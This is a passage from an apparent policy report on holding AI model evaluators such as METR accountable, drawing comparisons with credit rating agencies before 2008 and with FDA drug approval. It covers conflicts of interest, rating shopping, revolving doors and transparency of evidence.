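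Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy is that competitors might learn something, and a committee that keeps the report confidential would not tell them. But the report could leak, and the members would need help from reviewers who are cleared to read the evidence and can interpret training data. The committee would also struggle to compel an American company to comply. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena would be harder to refuse.

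### Why Cotra wants the evidence published

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued against opaque judgments in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra says it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Before people can agree on safety standards, they need a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what companies do about it, and how well that works, and they can't get that understanding from a verdict whose grounds they can't see.

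Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgment on every hard scientific question. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, and scientists who gain less from rapid progress could join the debate. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies hiring them.

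Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code its investigators used. The November assessment was much less transparent. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI explains most of the current acceleration. Cotra still relies on that finding, but an outsider who doesn't know the team has less reason to rely on it.

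The argument is more convincing for safety methods than for training methods. Everyone benefits when companies copy a better way to monitor agents, but copying a faster way to train them is the harm that Anthropic says it wants to prevent. A rule to publish details of safety methods and withhold details of training methods would work for many evaluations. It would help little with METR's question, because the evidence that research is speeding up consists largely of details about how companies are speeding it up.

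### Access, evidence and Audit Cards

An evaluator can have excellent access and still lack good grounds for its conclusion, a distinction reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). For example, an evaluator may have access to an engineer for an interview, but whether the interview is evidence depends on what the engineer could know, what the evaluator asked, and whether anything else confirmed the answer.

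When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR would have had to rerun a sample of the benchmarks to learn whether the scores were right.

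*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists what readers need to know to interpret an evaluation. An audit card would state who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It would also state when the results go out of date and where to send corrections. Throughout, evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. They could put all this in an existing report instead of a separate document.

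The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the item covering selection and payment. Only three reports, all from AI developers, gave any information on that last item, and none gave a full account. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute all scored zero on it.

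These scores measure how fully the evaluators reported, not how well they tested. A report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why. METR's November assessment would probably score much higher than its earlier reports, since it disclosed the payment terms, the job offer to a team member and the limits of its access. Readers could use a complete card to decide how far to trust METR's judgment on the redacted evidence, but they still could not judge that evidence themselves.

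### Who chooses the risks, the threshold and the burden of proof?

Even if all the evidence were public, someone would still have to choose which earlier period to compare recent progress with. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. As a hypothetical example, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its fastest sustained period, and now rises by 20. Progress has doubled compared with the average but is only two-thirds faster than in the fastest period, so the company has not met its threshold. METR's reported estimate has the same problem, because a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

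The required level of confidence can matter just as much. METR's interval for the benchmark figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so evaluators cannot be confident either way about whether a company has crossed a threshold of two. The same data can therefore justify business as usual if raising the alarm requires confidence that the company has crossed the threshold, or a pause if reassurance requires confidence that it has not.

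Anthropic wrote the threshold and announced when it had met it, while METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its own assessment. METR can criticize the threshold but cannot change it. No public body chose which risk METR should spend eleven weeks on. Another evaluator might have used the time to test whether Anthropic's models help people make weapons.

### The same few evaluators

When a few organizations assess every company, their choices affect the whole industry. METR has examined the four companies in its spring report and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A team that uses one method across companies can compare them fairly, but its mistakes can also affect several of them at once. For example, a single misconfiguration at Irregular put both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the open internet.

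Suppose each of three evaluators misses a certain danger one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2³). If they all use the same test and interpret it the same way, they all miss it in 20 percent of cases. Real evaluators fall somewhere in between, and hiring a third one helps little if it uses the same methods as the other two.

Government testing is concentrated too. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Other members supplied languages or tasks within a framework the leaders had set, including what counted as harm and which automated graders to use. Most members are from high-income countries, so a lack of money does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers also studied twelve African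 projects, where teams that designed an evaluation without controlling its computers, data, funding and model access had partial independence at most. Three joint tests are a small sample, and the study may miss unrecorded work because it relies on published documents.

Evaluators may also share an outlook. Cotra thanked Lifland and another member of the forecasting group for comments on the essay about acceleration, and four days later the group published its own shortened forecasts. The essay and the forecasts both relied on METR's assessment. Someone who read all three in the same week might take them for separate warnings, although they all rest on the same redacted evidence.

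However, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. When a finding surprises the people who made it, outsiders can be somewhat more confident, at least, that those people's beliefs did not produce it.

The argument for leaving these judgments to a small group is that few people can do the work. An evaluator has to understand how companies train models, recognize which internal measures are misleading, and persuade a company to give it access. A panel chosen for its variety of opinion but unable to interpret the data would miss more than METR does. But METR's own team disagreed about the central estimate. Members who disagree could each write a page explaining why, as dissenting judges do, so that readers learn which of the team's choices mattered most.

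### Measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it

If an evaluator reports that a model captured 6 flags out of 20 and that amateurs working alone captured 2, other experts can check this by repeating the test. Declaring the model safe enough to release also requires judging how much harm people should tolerate to get a useful product, and skill at testing models gives nobody special authority on that question.

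An evaluator that both tests models and sets the standard for them also has a reason, once it has declared a model acceptable, to play down later measurements that suggest otherwise. The NSA's director holds both jobs for cyber capabilities, so anyone who disputes the director's decision has to work out whether the test or the standard was at fault without seeing either.

Evaluators can't completely separate measuring a risk from judging whether it is acceptable. They make value judgments when they decide which dangers to test for and when to stop testing, and a minister who receives only a score may badly misread it. METR described the risk from Anthropic's July models as low without saying whether anyone should accept it, but many readers will take "low" to mean "low enough". METR could reduce the confusion by giving a range of probabilities and letting others decide whether to call the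 risk low.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR separates measuring risks from deciding what to do about them, but Anthropic still makes the decisions about its own models. In Connecticut's pilot, the state sets the risk standards instead, so voters who find them too lax or too strict can complain to someone they elected.

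## What does the record of credit rating agencies show?

American financial regulators wrote private evaluators' opinions into their rules, which gave the evaluators more power than Connecticut does. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. The agencies have graded huge numbers of bonds, and anyone can later see which ones defaulted. Researchers can therefore measure how payment, competition and job offers affect an evaluator's judgments, which nobody can yet do for evaluators of frontier AI.

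### How ratings acquired legal force

In 1909 John Moody published a book of grades for American railroad bonds. No law depended on the grades, and Moody based them largely on public information. Yet *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield (the return investors demand for holding it) rose, so investors evidently took his opinions seriously before any regulator told them to.

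For about sixty years, credit rating agencies earned their money from readers. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P began charging companies in 1974. One likely reason is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Under this issuer-pays model, the public reads ratings for free and the party being judged pays for them. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 percent of a bond's value for most transactions, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

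Regulators made credit ratings hard to do without. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals considered speculative. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and counted only ratings from agencies it recognized. Later rules for insurers and money market funds used the same short list of agencies.

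The law professor Frank Partnoy said the agencies were now selling a "regulatory license". A high grade let an issuer sell to investors who could not legally hold lower-rated bonds, or who had to set aside more capital to hold them. Issuers would pay for that access even if the grade gave investors no information, so an agency could keep its customers after a run of bad judgments. Moody's success in 1909 shows that ratings can also have value as information. But Partnoy argues that once the rules require ratings, the agencies' income no longer proves that the ratings have that value.

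### The mortgage ratings

Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, so the top one can be safe even if many borrowers stop paying. Banks then bundled tranches from many deals into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those too. The maximum size of the safe slice depended on how many loans would go bad at the same time, which the rating agencies had to estimate with little experience of a national fall in house prices.

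The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, only six private companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave it to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA.

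The commission blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, a shortage of staff and resources despite record profits, and the lack of meaningful public oversight. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with most of the growth coming from complex securities, according to a statement on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose investigators had studied Moody's and S&P.

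However, downgraded securities do not always lose money. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarizes work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who calculated that mortgage securities without government backing had lost less than $350 billion by the end of 2013, about 6.5 percent of their value before the crisis. AAA securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) did comparatively well. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends the issuer-pays model, reports that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years.

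The agencies' rankings therefore carried some information, but putting securities in the right order isn't enough when the law attaches consequences to each grade. If a rule lets a bank hold very little capital against anything rated AAA, that grade has to mean the same small risk for a mortgage security as for a company. Correcting the ratings also did damage. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate investigators concluded that the sudden mass downgrades, which began in July 2007, may have triggered the crisis more directly than any other single event.

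### What changed when issuers paid

The best evidence on how payment affects ratings comes from the four years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before July 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

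S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. That pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest. The comparison doesn't show which grades were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. The effect is also far too small to explain what happened to mortgage securities thirty years later.

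Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by a large agency. They compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. A 2009 draft of the study reported that 84 percent of the agency's adjustments to the model's figure were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The additions were largest for the deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model's AAA share was 42.6 percent and the agency's was 69.4 percent.

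Departing from a model can be good judgment, because an analyst may know something the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked whether the additions could be explained by the experience of a CDO's managers, insurance or other protections, and found that they could not. Deals with larger additions also had worse downgrades later, which should not have happened if the analysts had been using real knowledge. In the draft, they also found that only 1.4 percent of the AAA deals completed before April 2007 met the agency's published default risk standard for AAA. Nearly all of the others met the standard for AA.

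*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the division of a rating agency that rated new collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the department that monitored them afterwards. The two had different financial incentives. The rating division made more favorable assumptions about the same CDOs, and the deals for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded later. The agency had staff who could have noticed that these assumptions were too favorable, but it seems to have made little use of their judgment.

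Charging investors would not necessarily have solved the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants a high return but must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds benefits from a generous grade as much as the issuer does. This supports Partnoy's view that the rules that rely on ratings are part of the problem, whoever pays for the ratings.

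### Shopping for the best grade

Issuers can also get a generous rating without influencing any agency. Suppose three agencies each wrongly give a risky bond the top grade 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An issuer asks all three for a preliminary grade and publishes only the best. It fails to get a wrong top grade only if all three agencies are right:

1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488

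The issuer therefore gets an undeserved top grade 49 percent of the time, even though each agency errs only 20 percent of the time and none has acted dishonestly. If investors require two top grades, the figure drops to about 10 percent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), and if they require all three, it drops to 0.8 percent. Adding evaluators makes the public safer if all of them publish, but it does the opposite if the party under review decides which ones do.

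This kind of shopping is difficult with ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. To rate mortgage securities and CDOs, the agencies needed information that only the issuer had, so an issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding that information. Griffin and Tang add that the banks assembling CDOs had free use of the agencies' software and often knew the likely grade before applying. If a bank and an agency disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

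*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. If rating shopping were the only problem, the tranches with two should have been safer. Agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An agency afraid of losing a deal apparently moved toward its rival's answer, so the two ratings were not independent. Requiring two ratings would then protect investors much less than the 10 percent in the example suggests.

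Before the crisis, officials and investors often recommended more competition to fix bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch, between 1995 and 2006. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical difference in the data, S&P's ratings rose by the equivalent of one extra step, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five.

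The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it considered safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn think an agency protects its reputation because it expects high future profits, which competition reduces. Studies like this have a weakness, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They did not show that competition improved ratings, so neither study supports the old recommendation.

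Competition seems to help some other evaluators. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found good effects among stock analysts. Investors who use these analysts' advice pay them indirectly, and events soon confirm or refute the analysts' short-term forecasts. A bond rating, by contrast, may come ten or twenty years before the debt is due.

### Analysts who leave for clients

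Investment banks often hire rating analysts, and two studies seem at first to disagree about how this affects ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the grades that departing analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' grades for the same firms. The analysts inflated their future employers' grades before changing jobs, but not the grades of the other firms they rated, so general leniency does not explain the inflation.

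*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's who produced 24,406 ratings of securitized debt between 2000 and 2009. It measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank that worked on deals Moody's rated. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78 percent more likely to get such a job, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Analysts also became more accurate when banks were hiring more, which suggests the prospect of a job made them work harder.

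Kempf also found favoritism: analysts who rated a particular bank's deal generously were more likely to get a job at that bank, though being generous in general did not improve their chances of being hired. In an earlier version of the study, described by ProMarket, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate during their last year at Moody's. Both studies therefore found that departing analysts favored their future employers, but Kempf's also showed that ratings of those employers' securities were a small part of the analysts' work.

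Kempf concludes that banning all such moves would probably reduce accuracy more than a narrower rule against analysts joining firms they have recently rated. Applied to METR, the narrower rule would stop staff who had just assessed Anthropic from joining it, but would still let their colleagues do so.

### Which reforms changed anything

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made rating agencies easier to sue. The act also tried to weaken their regulatory license by requiring federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Federal bank regulators have largely replaced ratings with other measures of risk. But state regulators, who oversee insurance in the United States, still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against many of its investments.

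The act also gave the SEC an Office of Credit Ratings, which inspects every registered agency each year and publishes a summary of its findings. The inspectors check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest. They can't tell an agency that a rating is wrong, because American law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. That rule protects agencies from politicians who dislike a downgrade of government debt, for example. It also means that an agency with a bad model can pass its inspection if it applies the model consistently.

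Inspection and enforcement have led to penalties for rating agencies. In 2015 S&P agreed to stop rating one class of commercial mortgage securities for a year, after the SEC accused it of misleading investors about its methods. In 2022 it paid $20 million because its sales staff had pressed analysts over a mortgage deal in 2017. Before 2007 the SEC had no power to inspect agencies in this way. But the 2022 case suggests that ten years of rules had not stopped sales staff from putting pressure on analysts.

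Agencies must now publish the histories of their ratings, with a delay of up to a year for ratings that issuers pay for, so that outsiders can compare their records. The Senate investigators wanted the SEC itself to rank agencies by accuracy, but it has not done so. A related rule lets other agencies see the information an issuer gives the agency it hired, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. They have seldom done so, because nobody pays them for it.

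When an analyst goes to work for a client, the agency must carry out a look-back review of the ratings the analyst worked on for that client during the previous year and correct any that the conflict influenced. The agency conducts this review itself, and it is unclear how many ratings such reviews have changed. Agencies must also report many of these moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports. Cornaggia and colleagues used them to find the analysts they studied.

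In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised agencies since 2011. It can fine them or withdraw their registration, and in 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million over shareholders' conflicts of interest. Like the SEC, it is not allowed to interfere with the content of ratings, but there is some evidence that supervision affects them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers four agencies' ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, and finds that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate grades to win market share. This finding may not apply to ratings of mortgage securities.

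The boldest proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their own rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to create a board that would assign an agency to each new mortgage security or similar product. Agencies could no longer have won this business by being lenient, and the board could have sent more work to agencies with better records. Critics feared that a government board would make investors trust the ratings even more, and that agencies sure of getting work would put less effort into their ratings. The final act required a study instead of creating the board. The SEC completed the study in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013, and never set up an assignment system.

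The issuer-pays model therefore survived the crisis it helped to cause, and the three largest agencies still produce the great majority of ratings. The current worry is about private loans held by American life insurers, which smaller agencies often grade without publishing the results. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in October 2025 that these agencies may have commercial reasons to inflate their grades. State insurance regulators had already adopted a procedure that allows their own analysts, from January 2026, to challenge a rating that differs from their view by three steps or more. The reform is modest, but it lets a public body question an agency's judgment, which the SEC's inspections do not.

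### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

Lawmakers could easily create a regulatory license for AI. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers under the main American plans for independent verification organizations. In Connecticut's pilot, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. A developer would then have a reason to buy a certificate whether or not it was reliable evidence about the model, and to prefer the least demanding licensed organization.

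An unreleased model also resembles a CDO more than a corporate bond. Nobody can evaluate it without the developer's help, so a developer could show it to several evaluators and let only the most favorable one publish. Anyone can test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, much as Moody's can rate a company that refuses to pay. Models that companies release but keep on their own servers fall in between, because outsiders can query them but cannot inspect their training or internal use.

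AI evaluators resemble credit rating agencies less in how they are paid. METR takes no cash from the companies it assesses, and Transluce is working at OpenAI without a fee. The studies of agencies paid by issuers therefore apply more directly to Apollo, to commercial testers such as Irregular and to future certifiers. AI evaluators also don't award grades on a common scale, so a developer cannot yet advertise an AAA model. The lack of a common scale makes shopping for a lenient evaluator less profitable, but it also makes it harder for readers to notice that one evaluator is consistently more lenient than another.

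The largest difference from AI evaluation is that defaults eventually reveal bad ratings. If an agency says that 1 percent of the bonds in some grade will default and the true rate is 3 percent, about 150 of 5,000 such bonds will default instead of 50, and the mistake will be obvious. A dangerous AI model can easily go years without a serious accident, so a clean record would hardly distinguish a good evaluator from a bad one. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a bond keeps the same terms for years. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a model after each update, which would leave even less time for any one judgment to prove right or wrong.

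Kempf could measure accuracy using more than defaults because a separate team at Moody's kept re-rating the same securities. AI evaluators could collect similar evidence if a second team regularly repeated their work. But even with that team and thousands of securities to learn from, Moody's kept giving top ratings through 2006 and began its mass downgrades only in July 2007, after investors had bought the securities.

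## How are drug regulators held to account, and does it work?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Moody's could give a bad security a low grade but could not stop a bank from selling it. Because drug manufacturers need the FDA's approval, they hand over their trial data, which the agency's reviewers often reanalyze. The FDA has to explain its decisions to more people than any AI evaluator does, and outsiders have found many of its mistakes. But its leaders can avoid some of this scrutiny, and have sometimes done so in the most disputed cases.

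### Who can question a decision

When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes the reviews its physicians and statisticians wrote. Under a 2007 law, these must include a summary of any disagreements within the team and how officials settled them. The agency may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, though the agency does not have to follow the vote. If it approves a new drug without consulting a committee, it must say why.

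A manufacturer whose drug the FDA rejects can appeal to more senior officials, ask for a hearing and finally go to federal court. Most fix the problem and apply again. People who think the FDA was too lenient have a harder time in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by anti-abortion doctors against rules that had made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get, because the rules had not injured the doctors. Government immunity also protects the agency from most claims for damages.

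Congress sets the FDA's budget and can question its officials, and the Senate confirms its commissioner. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, can investigate the agency.

The FDA keeps checking drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers liver failure cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Manufacturers must report serious side effects, and the FDA searches insurance and hospital records through its Sentinel system. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the strongest kind on a label) and 59 safety announcements, affecting 32 percent of the drugs. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

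These events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval. The FDA grants this approval on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs later had a safety action, though the FDA withdrew only two for safety reasons. A new warning often means that the monitoring worked, and it doesn't prove the approval was wrong.

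At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a committee of experts nominated by the member states assesses each drug, and the European Commission makes the legal decision, usually following the committee's advice. The EMA publishes assessments of refused drugs as well as approved ones, with the reasons of any members who disagreed. A company can request a re-examination led by different committee members, or go to court. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because of an outside expert's conflict of interest.

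### How often the FDA follows its advisers

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) studied 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes. The committees may not have caused that agreement, since advisers may correctly guess what the agency will do, or officials may arrange the meeting to get the answer they want.

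The FDA approved 8 of 66 new drugs within a year of an advisory committee voting against them. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 that no committee had voted on again. New evidence had often arrived in the meantime, but the agency rarely asked the advisers to look at it. An earlier study, which followed drugs for only a year, found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was usually stricter.

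The committees also met less often, 18 times in 2021 compared with 50 in 2012. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. The agency chooses which questions to ask the committees and asks few, so a high rate of agreement with them means less.

Agency leaders can overrule staff too. In 2016, the director of the FDA's drug center approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, despite a negative committee vote and objections from the center's reviewers. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the director had voiced concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's survival.

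### Visible and invisible mistakes

Suppose the FDA approves a drug that kills 100 people. Their families can learn what happened, lawyers can sue the manufacturer, and Congress can summon the commissioner. Now suppose the agency takes a year longer than necessary to review a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year. Those 1,000 people die of their disease, and nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious.

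Researchers have tried to measure the harm from delays in approving drugs. In 1973 Sam Peltzman found that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. A year later, William Wardell documented a "drug lag" by comparing the United States with countries where the same drugs were already on sale. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that the usual standard of proof is far too strict for a disease like pancreatic cancer. Under that standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. A calculation that weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one would allow 24 to 28 percent. But patients would then pay for more useless drugs and suffer their side effects.

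The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's conduct by its concern for its reputation among scientists, politicians, patients and the public. *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that much of the agency's authority comes from this reputation, so it is most cautious where approving a harmful drug would most damage its standing. The theory also explains why the FDA sometimes hurries when patients organize and make delay visible, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated had wealthier advocacy groups and more press coverage.

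Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies since 1990 that tested such influences on approvals, and Carpenter led five of them. Ten of the 15 mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, not what it decided or whether it was right.

### Fees, deadlines and jobs

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to decide on 90 percent of applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and within 6 months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

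Patients gained from the faster reviews, but researchers disagree about what made them faster. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that every 100 extra staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, regardless of who paid for them, so taxpayer funding might have worked as well as fees. Mary Olson (2004) found that the fee system shortened reviews by 34 percent even after allowing for the extra resources, which suggests that its deadlines mattered too.

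The fees give the FDA little reason to favor any one drug. A manufacturer pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American regulator, as banks could take a CDO to a more lenient rating agency. Carpenter and colleagues found no evidence that larger or more politically active firms benefited more from the fee system. Critics still say the fees turn the industry into the FDA's client, and the industry as a whole can press for faster reviews when it negotiates the agency's performance goals every five years.

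Faster reviews may have reduced drug safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals were 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times. Of the drugs approved in those months, 14 percent later got a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA said it could not replicate these figures. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

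In July 2008 Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs (about 13) and 5 percent of 226 (about 11). With counts this small, a few disputed warnings could change the result noticeably. Carpenter published the data and a 151-page memo so that others could check.

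The dispute continued over a larger follow-up study. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, corrected errors in the study's data, adjusted for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. At least one of the three, Clark Nardinelli, had worked for the FDA as an economist. Downing and colleagues separately found about 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near a deadline. A link seems likely, but it doesn't show that haste caused the harm, because hard cases also take longer to review. Before the dispute ended, the FDA had authorized managers to miss a deadline if they needed to, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

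Some FDA reviewers later work for the companies whose drugs they assessed. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) used the FDA's published reviews to identify 55 reviewers of blood and cancer drugs, then looked for their later jobs. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that 15 of the 26 who had left worked or consulted for the drug industry, and that Bien and Prasad could not trace eight reviewers. Bien and Prasad found no impropriety but, unlike the studies of rating analysts, did not test whether reviewers who later joined the industry had been more lenient. EMA staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the agency can forbid work related to their last three years there.

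### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach, in May 1999. The next year, a trial by its manufacturer, Merck, found at least four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA's advisers discussed the problem in public in February 2001, but the agency could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The warning did not appear until April 2002.

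David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, studied the records of 1.4 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. In 2004 he found that high doses of Vioxx more than tripled the risk of serious heart disease, and he later said that his superiors had pressed for softer conclusions. The safety staff could only advise the office that had approved the drug. As at Moody's, the original judgment was slow to change after monitoring staff raised doubts.

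Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because another of its trials found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. According to the published analysis, the danger appeared after 18 months of use. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that the journal later corrected this, and that its statistical consultant did not think the data showed that shorter use was safe.

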